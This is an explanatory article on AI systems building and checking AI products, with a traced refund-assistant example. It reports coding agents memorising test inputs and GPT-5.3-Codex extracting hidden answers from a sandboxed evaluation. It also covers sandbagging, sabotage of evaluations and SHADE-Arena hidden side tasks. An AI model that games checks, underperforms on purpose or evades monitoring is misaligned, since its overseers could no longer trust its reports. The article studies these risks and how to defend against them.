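# Using AI to build, test and refine AI products, and the problem of AI checking its own work

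## How AI is used to build AI products, and what an independent check is

An AI product is software with a trained model inside it, such as a chatbot, an assistant that answers a company's customers, or a tool that summarises medical records. Building one takes ordinary software engineering plus some work specific to AI, mainly preparing the data the model learns from and evaluating how the model behaves. At the start of the 2020s, people did almost all of this work themselves. Developers now give much of it to AI systems, especially coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files, run programs and revise their work over many steps.

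AI also does much of the checking. The builder is the model or agent that produces engineering work, and the checker is the test suite, program, model or person that judges it. In self-referential assurance, the checker is the builder itself or a closely related model, so part of the evidence for the product's quality comes from the system whose quality is in question. This kind of assurance can be sound. The danger is shared failure, in which the builder's errors and the checker's misses coincide more often than they would by chance.

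### One development cycle, step by step

Work starts from a specification, a written statement of what the product must do. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes spec-driven development, in which a person sets down the intent in a specification and then delegates the implementation to an agent. AI is already used at this stage to review plans. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs an application that compares a project's design document with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use, and lists likely weaknesses with suggested remedies. Anthropic says the tool saved most of its application security team's time.

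A coding agent then writes the code. It breaks the task into parts, edits the project's files, runs the tests and fixes what fails, repeating this until every check it can see passes. An AI product's code includes the code that trains and runs the model, so some of this work affects how AI itself is trained and run. According to Turing Post, OpenAI reports using its GPT-5.6 Sol model to speed up the low-level routines on which its models run in production.

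A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Engineers call the source of the correct answer the oracle. For a function that adds two numbers, the oracle is arithmetic. For a refund policy, it is the specification, or more exactly somebody's reading of it. In a typical workflow, Sion and April write, the agent that implements the specification also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and reports that the change is ready. Some companies filter the tests a model generates. Meta's TestGen-LLM, which Sion and April cite, keeps a test only if it builds, passes reliably and raises coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute), and most candidates fail at least one of those conditions. A test that fails because the existing code is wrong is also discarded, so a filter like this protects against later breakage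 but does little about errors already present.

The next step is review, in which somebody reads the proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared codebase. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel and then verify one another's findings to remove false alarms. The company runs it on nearly every pull request, and the share that receives substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. A human still decides whether to approve the change. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, summarises a more recent account of how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles its own changes. Every AI reviewer in that process is Claude. One instance runs the tests, a second reads the change without having seen the first one's conversation, others look for bugs and vote on each finding, and a separate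 pass checks security.

The finished model's behaviour is harder to evaluate with ordinary automated tests, because a request for advice on a lease, for example, has no single expected answer. Developers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that grades the output of another model or its own output against written criteria. Large laboratories also use people to evaluate their models. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI combines automated evaluations with expert review, and that Google adds specialists who try by hand to break the model's safeguards.

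AI also produces some of the training data for the next version of the model. Meta's Self-Taught Evaluator, for example, is an AI judge trained on AI-generated examples. In an interview for Brodsky's *Who watches the AI watchers?*, Kush Varshney of IBM compared this arrangement to holding a microphone close to a loudspeaker, where any noise in the loop grows. An error in training data can outlast a bug in code because it can pass into the next model and then into what that model helps build.

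Finally, someone decides whether to release the product. Much of the evidence for that decision has never left the company. If an agent built the product, the person deciding may be looking at passing checks that the same agent wrote, selected or adjusted.

### How much of the work AI now does

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and they count different things. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines of code merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining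 lines were written by automatic generators, not people.

A newer figure emerged as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, for which it filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, and the company also uses it to run experiments, generate and process training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or disclose how much of the generated code reaches production without human retouching. Anthropic also acknowledges that several of its operating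 metrics rest on internal data that no third party has verified. The move from 80% in May to 90% in September may therefore reflect growth, a different unit, or both.

Claims about how much code AI writes call for caution. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When articles that autumn reported him as saying this had happened at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim.

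Reported shares of AI-written code are lower outside the leading laboratories. Fortune (2026) gives about 30% for Microsoft, based on a remark by its chief executive in April 2025, and a similar figure for Salesforce. It also cites a study in *Science* that found a share of 29% for Python functions by US programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. All of these figures predate the coding agents of 2026, which explains part of the gap between them and Anthropic's 90%.

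The share of code written by AI does not show who decided what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to address this with a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person. At AL3, the model does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, labelled "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. In August, Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the measured work, up from under 1% in February, and at AL3 or above for more than 90%. None of the work was at AL5, as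 Campbell (2026) also reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

So "leads" means something weaker here than in ordinary speech. The 26% is also a company's rating of its own work, since Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic lists among the method's risks the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard methodology across laboratories. These weaknesses don't make the number wrong, but outsiders have no way to check it. Other evidence on automated AI research has a similar problem. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

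### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification, and the product built to it, are what people need. Everyday talk about "testing" doesn't distinguish the two.

Sion and April write the distinction in logical notation, following earlier work by Zave and Jackson. Let R be what the stakeholders require, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment in which the product will run, and P the program. A correct development satisfies

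S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S.

The symbol ⊨ can be read as "guarantees". Verification checks the right-hand condition, that the program guarantees everything in the specification. Validation checks the left-hand condition, that the stakeholders get what they require if the specification holds and the world is as the developers assumed.

They illustrate their method with a document storage service whose specification says that a user can read only the documents they own. A checker can test this rule thoroughly by trying direct requests, searches, exports and expired logins, and by looking for any route by which one user could reach another's file. But the rule as written also prevents an administrator from reading everything, and perhaps nobody meant that. Testing against the specification can't settle whether administrators should have that access, because only the people who need the service can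 answer that. An AI checker can notice the ambiguity and report it. If it instead chooses an interpretation without telling anyone, it is making a product decision and presenting it as a test result.

The assumptions in W can be wrong even when the program passes its test and the specification is right. Suppose the same service takes payments, and a test shows that retrying a failed payment never charges the customer twice. If the test environment has one server and the real service runs several copies at once, the result may not hold for the real service.

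### Three kinds of independence, and a fourth that the standard does not supply

Long before language models existed, engineers concluded that whoever produces critical software should not be the only judge of whether it works. IEEE Standard 1012, the professional standard for verification and validation, divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they answer to a different organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers do not control their budget. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that, under the standard, independent verification and validation is done by an organisation that has all three kinds of independence.

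Sion and April adapt technical, managerial and financial independence to agents. A technically independent checker does not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and may run on a different model. For managerial independence, the builder's own control loop must not be able to start, configure or stop the checker. Financial independence has no direct counterpart for agents, so they substitute independence of incentive, which means the checker's objective must not depend on the builder's success, as it would if the checker were rewarded when the pipeline passes its checks.

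All of these describe relationships between people or agents, but a buyer of assurance wants a statistical property, that the checker's misses are unrelated to the builder's errors. Organisational separation was always a proxy for that, and not a very reliable one even among humans. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which both papers cite, 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Eckhardt and Lee had already given the theoretical reason, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate authors make mistakes on the same ones.

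Ghanem argues that shared models weaken the stand-in further. A bank might build a payments system with a coding agent and hire an outside firm to check it. The firm satisfies the standard because it has its own staff, management and protected budget, but it uses the same model for its reviews. When checking, the model may tend to overlook the faults it tends to introduce when building. If so, multiplying the two error rates underestimates how many faults get through. Using another vendor's model helps only partly, because vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same errors. This is evidence that models make similar errors as builders, but it doesn't show that a model acting as a checker misses the same faults. Ghanem calls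 the wider claim, that models fail together across building, defending and attacking software, a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

A human checker can lose statistical independence too, simply by reading the model's verdict before forming a view.

### Four ways a self-check fails

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both, even if it is careful and has no bad incentive. For example, a shop's specification might grant a discount on orders "over 100 euros", and the agent might take this to include an order of exactly 100. It then writes code that grants the discount at 100 and a test that expects it. The test passes even though the code violates the specification, and rerunning it would not reveal the error. Having a second agent write the tests removes the problem only if that agent reads the specification for itself and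 does not pick up the mistaken reading from the first agent's code or notes.

Incomplete attention means failing to check something. A builder that has understood everything correctly will still test only the behaviour it thought of, and going back over the same list won't reveal what it missed. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) measured a version of this problem in AI judges in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. In their example, an assistant tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks, but never mentions a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a violation when given only a rule on regulated advice. When given the whole OpenAI Model Spec, a long document of behavioural rules that includes the same one, it found no violation. The inconsistency was almost always towards leniency, and it grew with the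 number of rules for every model they tested. A team that gives its judge the complete policy at once may therefore be getting a more lenient check than it realises.

An AI judge may score a summary from its own model family higher than an equally good one from a competitor's. This grading bias is called self-preference, and researchers have measured it in experiments. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) covers Google's guidance on auditing AI judges, which lists self-preference alongside a bias towards longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the options, and too much weight on grammar and formatting. These other distortions can also inflate scores when builder and judge come from one family, since a builder that tends to produce long, neatly formatted answers will score well with a judge that favours them.

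The remaining failure is optimising for the test instead of the goal. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example Anthropic gives from safety evaluation. A model that refuses every question touching on suicide or self-harm will do well on a test that counts refusals, but it will fail the person in crisis who needed support or a route to human help. Coding agents can fail in a similar way on software tests. When a task ends once the tests pass, passing works as a reward, and far more programs pass a finite set of tests than meet the specification. Sion and April cite agents that memorised the test inputs instead of solving the general problem. The usual way to detect this is a held-out test, which the builder never sees while working. Sion and April define the "evaluation gap" as the probability of passing the visible tests minus the probability of passing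 hidden tests drawn from the same specification.

The four can occur together, but it is useful to distinguish them because a fix for one may not fix another. For example, hiding the tests from the builder prevents memorised answers, but it doesn't help when every reader misreads an ambiguous sentence.

### The case for letting AI check AI

The argument for using AI to check AI's work begins with volume. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the registration statement gives a factor of more than 45 for code contributed in the third quarter. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, but someone still has to read those lines. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company reports that its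 customers say many of their changes are skimmed instead of read closely. Monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August, and that more than a billion agent decisions were analysed that month. Automated systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Without AI, most of that activity would not be checked at all.

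AI checkers also find flaws. Anthropic retrospectively estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found eighteen previously unknown flaws in real open-source software, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to Ghanem. On the Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code and reviews all of it, the number of merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%, according to paddo.

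These results are good evidence that AI review is better than no review, and probably better than a hurried human one. They are less direct evidence about a model checking its own work. The organisers of the DARPA contest planted the faults, so the systems were not looking for their own mistakes. Anthropic presents its retrospective as Claude catching what the company's engineers had missed, which makes it mainly a test of AI on human errors. The falling reversal rate does come from a team where Claude both builds and checks. But a team reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the rate may not yet include errors that were missed in both building and checking.

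## Finding where a system helps produce the evidence about itself

A decision to release a product usually rests on test results, reviews and scores. If one model family helped produce several of these, they can all repeat the same mistake, and counting the passes won't reveal it. To find where this could happen, a team has to trace each item back to the people, documents and programs it came from.

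### Tracing a result to its origins

A reviewer can start by listing the claims the decision depends on, such as "the assistant applies our refund policy correctly", and the evidence for each. For each piece of evidence, the reviewer then asks who wrote the specification, the artefact under test (the code, prompt, dataset or model), the oracle, the program that runs the test, and the summary that the decision-maker reads.

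An intermediate version can hide who wrote the specification. A model may have condensed a twelve-page policy into a one-page prompt that everybody has worked from since. In the trace, the model then counts as the specification's author. The artefact is usually easier to trace because version control records each change, though a person's name on a change doesn't prove that they wrote it.

Identifying the oracle takes more care. Engineers often create a test by running the new code and saving its output as the expected result. If an agent does this, the artefact becomes its own oracle. An AI judge determines the correct answer by interpreting a grading guide, so the record should also include who wrote the guide.

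The program that runs the test, called the harness, selects the cases, extracts the product's answers and computes the score. If it marks a case as skipped instead of failed whenever the product takes too long, the pass rate goes up without the product getting better. Summaries can distort the evidence in a similar way, because whoever picks ten conversations out of a thousand for an executive determines most of what the executive can notice.

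An evaluator should trace each answer about where the evidence came from back to something the system under test did not influence. This could be a decision by the person who owns the requirement, a record of what actually happened, or a rule such as arithmetic. "The test team supplied the expected answers" is not an end point if the team worked from a model's notes. The evaluator's record should name the exact model version and the instructions and files it had, because "AI-assisted" is too vague to compare with anything.

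The next step is to look for places where the same model, or a related one, appears more than once. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of roles, so the same checker may be independent of one builder and correlated with another. A tool that was an independent reviewer for last year's product can stop being one when the team changes its coding agent.

The last step is to choose a specific error and ask whether the item of evidence would look different if the system had made that error. If it would look the same, it is not evidence that the system avoided the error, even if the number is impressive.

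### A refund assistant, traced

Suppose an online shop builds an assistant to handle refund requests. The shop's policy allows returns "within 30 days of receipt". The head of customer service, who wrote the policy, meant 30 days after the goods arrive, but the model family that the shop uses interprets "receipt" as the slip of paper and counts from the date of purchase. A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 10 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. The assistant wrongly refuses because it counts 35 days from purchase, when only 26 days have passed since delivery.

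One model family wrote the code, the tests and the grades. The table traces the evidence the shop might show its manager. A result can still be true despite the misreading but be useless for detecting it, so the last column separates whether each result holds from whether it could help detect the misreading.

| Evidence | Where the correct answer came from | What the model family did | If the family misreads "receipt" |
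|---|---|---|---|
| 400 automated tests of the refund code, all passing | The coding agent's reading of the policy | Wrote the code, tests and expected results | Does not survive: every test still passes |
| Clean code review by a second instance in a fresh session | The second instance's reading of the policy | Reviewed the code | Probably does not survive: the second instance is likely to read the word the same way |
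| Average grade of 4.7 out of 5 on 1,000 sample conversations | A grading guide based on the policy | Wrote the guide and gave the grades | Does not survive: wrong refusals earn full marks |
| Check that no refund exceeds the price paid | Payment records and arithmetic | Wrote the script | Remains true, but concerns amounts and not dates |
| Comparison with 200 requests that staff decided last year | Staff decisions in the shop's records | Nothing; an engineer wrote the comparison | Survives, and exposes the error if the sample includes slow deliveries |
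| 30 cases that the head of customer service answered by hand | The owner of the policy | Nothing | Survives, and exposes the error if a case turns on the delivery date |
| Complaints from a two-week pilot, sorted into justified and unjustified | Customers for the complaints, the model for the sorting | Sorted the complaints | The raw complaints survive; the sorted count hides the error |
| Release summary with a manager's signature | Whatever the model chose to include | Selected and worded the findings | Does not survive unless the manager reads the underlying cases |

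The tests, the code review and the grades produced more than 1,400 favourable results, but they all depend on how one model family interpreted one word. The 30 cases answered by hand could be better evidence than all of those results if they include an order that took a week to arrive.

The second instance's review is the hardest to classify. A fresh session keeps out the builder's notes but doesn't change how the model tends to interpret a phrase. The two instances might still interpret a phrase this ambiguous differently. We can use a trace to identify the pair that needs measuring, but not to determine how often the two would differ.

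The staff decisions are independent of the model because people made them, but they may still be wrong. If some employees counted from the purchase date last year, the records contain the same misreading, and the comparison will miss the error.

### Six things that two roles can share

Suppose the shop replaces its AI judge with another vendor's model. The builder and judge now have different names in the trace, but they may still make the same mistake. Ghanem calls the things that shape a role's errors its "generative substrate" and divides them into six dimensions. Each dimension has a way to test for overlap, which is a matter of degree.

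A change of vendor affects data provenance less than any other dimension. If both models learned from the same web pages, they may have picked up the same associations for "receipt". An attacker who plants misleading material in a public source may also corrupt both the builder and the checker. Ghanem proposes that vendors disclose how far their training data overlap, and that testers plant traceable markers, called canaries, in public sources to see which models absorb them. Customers will struggle to apply the disclosure test today. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that accompanies the model's release and describes its testing, Anthropic lists categories of training data such as public internet text, licensed data and opted-in user conversations. These categories are too broad for anyone to calculate the overlap with another vendor's data.

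Two products can share a model lineage because they run on the same base weights (the numerical parameters that a model learns) or because one developer trained its model on the outputs of the other's. Related models can make nearly identical errors, and an input designed to fool one may fool both. Evaluators can check for shared errors by giving both models material with known faults and comparing which faults each one misses.

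The training and alignment procedure, which Ghanem groups with the vendor, covers the later stages in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour with feedback and safety training. Models from one vendor can acquire the same habits about what to refuse or which security measures to add. Self-preference also falls into this category. A team can test for these effects by hiding who wrote each answer from the judge and seeing whether the scores change, or by comparing how much errors overlap among one vendor's models with how much they overlap across vendors.

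The toolchain and context are easier to inspect because the team controls them. If the shop's assistant and its new judge both retrieve the refund policy from the same out-of-date help page, they will agree on the wrong rule even if different companies trained them. They might also both obey a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in the text they process. Ghanem's tests are to audit the configuration and to plant harmless injections to see whether both roles respond.

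The method of verification also matters. A language model's judgement is learned, whereas a type checker or a calculator follows fixed rules and a formal proof follows logic. Tools that follow rules don't share a model's blind spots for the faults they cover. The relevant test is therefore to list which fault types each tool can detect and compare errors for each type. In the refund case, no tool on that list would detect errors about the meaning of the policy.

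The remaining dimension is what the oracle is based on. A check may compare the product with the model's own expectation, with a written specification, or with the requirement the product exists to meet. An ordinary program can apply the wrong date rule perfectly, so using one gives no protection against a wrong rule that came from the model. Ghanem recommends that the owner of the requirement review the specification, and that teams add canary cases at the level of the requirement. For the shop, the review could be one question to the head of customer service about which date the 30 days are counted from.

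According to Ghanem, choosing another vendor removes the overlap in training procedure but only part of the overlap in model lineage. The shop's new judge would therefore leave most of the overlap in place, including the part that caused the wrong refusals. The dimensions come from argument and other people's experiments, and they aren't weighted, so a team can't use them to work out which overlap will do the most damage. An experiment Ghanem cites gives some reason to take the basis of the oracle seriously. Coding agents produced 48 programs from one specification, and their common failures clustered where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

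### Two laboratory cases

Developers of coding agents have documented arrangements much like the refund assistant's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model, released on 5 February, as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Early versions helped the team debug the training run, manage deployment and diagnose test results. The research team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to follow patterns during training, analyse the quality of interactions, propose fixes and build applications that let researchers compare the model's behaviour with its predecessors'. Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness around the model and to find faults in how that harness presented context.

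In one example, GPT‑5.3‑Codex carried out almost every step in producing the evidence about itself. During early testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn than before. The model devised several simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users responded and how far each task had progressed. It then ran the rules over all the session logs and wrote a report concluding that users were happier and that it made more progress with fewer questions.

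A person asked the question, but the model under study chose the measures, applied them and wrote the summary. The matching rules are deterministic, so anyone can rerun them and get the same counts, but that doesn't show whether the patterns the model chose are a fair measure of "progress". The result may well be right, and a researcher could easily test it by labelling a random sample of sessions by hand, without seeing the rules, and comparing the counts. In the announcement, OpenAI presents these uses as a way to speed up development and doesn't discuss that the model could distort evidence about itself.

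Anthropic did discuss this problem in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, the company used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the system built to measure its capabilities. It also warned that teams working to short deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

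Anthropic accepted the risk for Opus 4.6 because it considered models trained under its current practices unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not describe the mitigations.

The trace shows that Opus 4.6 was involved in the harness and the summary, as well as being the artefact under evaluation. Anthropic also considered other inputs when deciding whether to release it. A separate internal team reviewed and criticised the report on the model's capabilities, outside experts tried to break its safeguards, and the company consulted external experts on the final results.

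Benchmark tasks no longer gave a clear answer to the important question of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 employees. None of them ultimately thought it could. The model had little part in producing this evidence, but the evidence is weak for other reasons. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that five of the 16 had first answered that such a replacement was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

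### Is the reason for accepting the risk circular?

Soon after the release, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, relayed the forecaster Peter Wildeford's concerns about how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models were carrying out. One reason for trusting the evaluation is that Anthropic found no dangerous goals, but if the model helped to maintain the tools used to look for them, that finding depends partly on the model's honesty. The system card doesn't specify which evaluations Claude worked on, so an outsider can't tell how far this applies.

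Anthropic gave a fuller answer a few days later in a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals even if it had them. In ordinary internal use, the model sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident. Anthropic reasoned that a model this unreliable could not keep up a deception across many tests and a large number of monitored interactions. It also cited SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which the model tries to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was not strong evidence, partly because nobody had measured how well humans do.

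The argument from unreliability partly avoids the circularity, because staff can see a deleted file without any evaluation software. Anthropic also had evidence that didn't depend on the model's word. It had made or prompted models to misbehave and then checked whether its auditing methods caught them, much like planting bugs to test a code reviewer. A fully automated audit found the planted quirk in 7 of 10 cases. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and raised no alarm about two benign ones. But these were earlier models, and the company had worked hard to conceal the planted trait in only one of its exercises. One of the quirks the fully automated audit missed was a model quietly underperforming on research, the kind of behaviour the sabotage report was concerned with.

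METR reviewed the case and agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals from the assessment. It suspected that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came from public use rather than from tests, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

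The exchange focused on deliberate deception, but a model can also spoil an evaluation by accident. For example, while repairing a grading script, it could mistakenly make malformed answers count as correct. Neither good character nor an inability to keep secrets would prevent that. Ordinary errors do end up in published evaluations. Anthropic told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the true success rate was probably lower than the published figure. Nothing suggests that Claude caused the problems. METR took the disclosure as a small reason to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

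Some of Anthropic's checks separated the model from its grader, but only slightly. In one set of tests, Opus 4.6 acted as a monitor and could overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. Using the previous model keeps a model from grading its own work, but the two models share a vendor, much of their training and probably much of their data. METR recommended using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying the models' judgements. It also advised Anthropic to monitor nearly all of its internal Claude Code use, up from 10%.

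Anthropic treats the problem as ongoing in its later reports. Its February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code use and of pull requests among the company's safeguards. The threat model in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, includes a system tampering with its developer's work, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the update to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole. Anyone tracing a model's influence on the evidence therefore also needs evidence that the safeguards against that influence work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledges in a later risk report that its clearest evaluations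 have saturated and no longer register gains in capability.

### Freezing the evaluator

A team can cut one of these connections by keeping the evaluator the same while the product changes. It stores the test cases, the test harness, and the judge's exact version and instructions where the builder can't edit them. The team can then compare scores from March and June, and the builder can't raise its score by changing the test.

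Keeping the evaluator out of a system's reach takes some engineering. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and scored those agents on hidden problems. They kept the correct answers in a separate container (an isolated software environment) that returned only limited feedback. They added the script and password for the final test to the builder's container only after development had ended. GPT‑5.3‑Codex still found a way to extract correct answers during an ordinary development run.

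Another AI agent, which Lu and colleagues used to audit the code and logs, discovered the attempt. They tested this auditor in eight trials that gave the builder a strong incentive to cheat, and it agreed with a human on all eight. But seven of the eight were violations, so an auditor that reported a violation every time would have agreed on seven. The trials show that the auditor can recognise cheating under pressure, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would accuse an honest builder.

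A secure evaluator keeps any faults it had when the team froze it. The refund judge will make the same mistake of counting from the purchase date in every version. If the shop extends its return period to 45 days, the judge will start to penalise correct answers. The builder can also adapt to a test it never sees, because each round of scores shows which changes raise the score.

A fixed test can also detect only so much improvement. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group led from the University of Cambridge, found that when self-editing agents searched for a long time against an unchanging evaluation, progress stalled. The surviving candidates all scored about the same, so the scores no longer showed which was better.

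The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a proposed solution, replaces evaluators only at set checkpoints. A new evaluator must outperform the current one on a fixed set of real examples with known answers, by a margin unlikely to be luck. If it does, the system deletes all the old evaluator's scores and has the candidates evaluated again. In a control experiment that kept the old scores, the new evaluator barely changed the ranking. Similarly, a team on a simpler project that changes its AI judge should rescore earlier versions of its product with the new judge before claiming improvement.

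The method gave promising results in short runs. When Iacob and colleagues used it to develop agents that write research papers, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted the papers 1.78 times as often as those from a system with a fixed evaluator. This result needs tracing too, because the panel included a reviewer that the method itself had produced. The gain also varied widely between reviewers, with acceptance rising from 12% to 43% for one but only from 1% to 2% for another.

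Even when evaluators are replaced on schedule, the known answers limit what their replacements can be tested on. If none of those answers involves a slow delivery, a challenger that understands "receipt" correctly has no advantage over one that doesn't. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests adding other objectives, with the known answers as a guardrail. In a test of this approach, the AI reviewers were biased, accepting machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human ones. To address this, replacements were rewarded for catching the machine-written papers their predecessors had let through.

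Separate roles can also depend on the same machinery. In the coding experiments, nine in ten of the accepted edits changed machinery that the coder and the reviewer both used. Iacob and colleagues count this as an efficiency, since one good edit tends to improve both. But one bad edit can also weaken both, which is a problem for a team that relies on the reviewer to catch the coder's mistakes. Only the fixed examples protect against this.

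## Deciding how much independent checking the risk calls for

A team can't check every change in every possible way, so it has to decide which changes need a checker that shares little with the builder. Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial control systems faced a similar problem long before coding agents existed. A faulty compiler can put an error into a product whose source code is correct, and a faulty test program can hide one. Under these industries' standards, engineers can either gather evidence that the tool is trustworthy or check what it produces. The same reasoning applies to a shop's refund assistant, although the standards don't cover it.

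### Aircraft

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a basis for approving airborne software. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises it as one acceptable means of compliance, along with DO-330, a companion standard on software tools, in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The European counterpart to the circular, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, still relied on the standard's European edition in July 2026.

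A safety assessment first determines how severe the consequences would be if a function failed. That severity sets the software level, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level D, where the effects would be minor. Developers must meet more objectives at the higher levels, and people other than the author must verify more of them.

If a team automates some of that work with a tool, it must qualify the tool when it relies on it to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying the output, according to Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools. Qualifying a tool means assembling evidence that it is dependable enough to replace the work it takes over. The amount of evidence depends on the software level and on what the tool could do wrong. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* gives the three criteria and the resulting tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1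 is the strictest.

| What the tool could do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the team also uses its result to justify cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

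Suppose a program proves that a piece of code never divides by zero. If the team uses the program only to replace a manual search for that fault, criterion 3 applies. If the team also drops some of its tests because of the proof, criterion 2 applies. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that a team using a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them. At Levels A and B, the tool therefore needs TQL-4, which requires a description of its every function and verification that the tool matches that description. If the supplier can't provide this material, the team may qualify the tool at TQL-5 but must keep the filter it wanted to remove.

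The rule also applies to software used to develop or verify a tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) confirms that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, a team must qualify that software too, unless it verifies the software's output.

### Cars and industrial equipment

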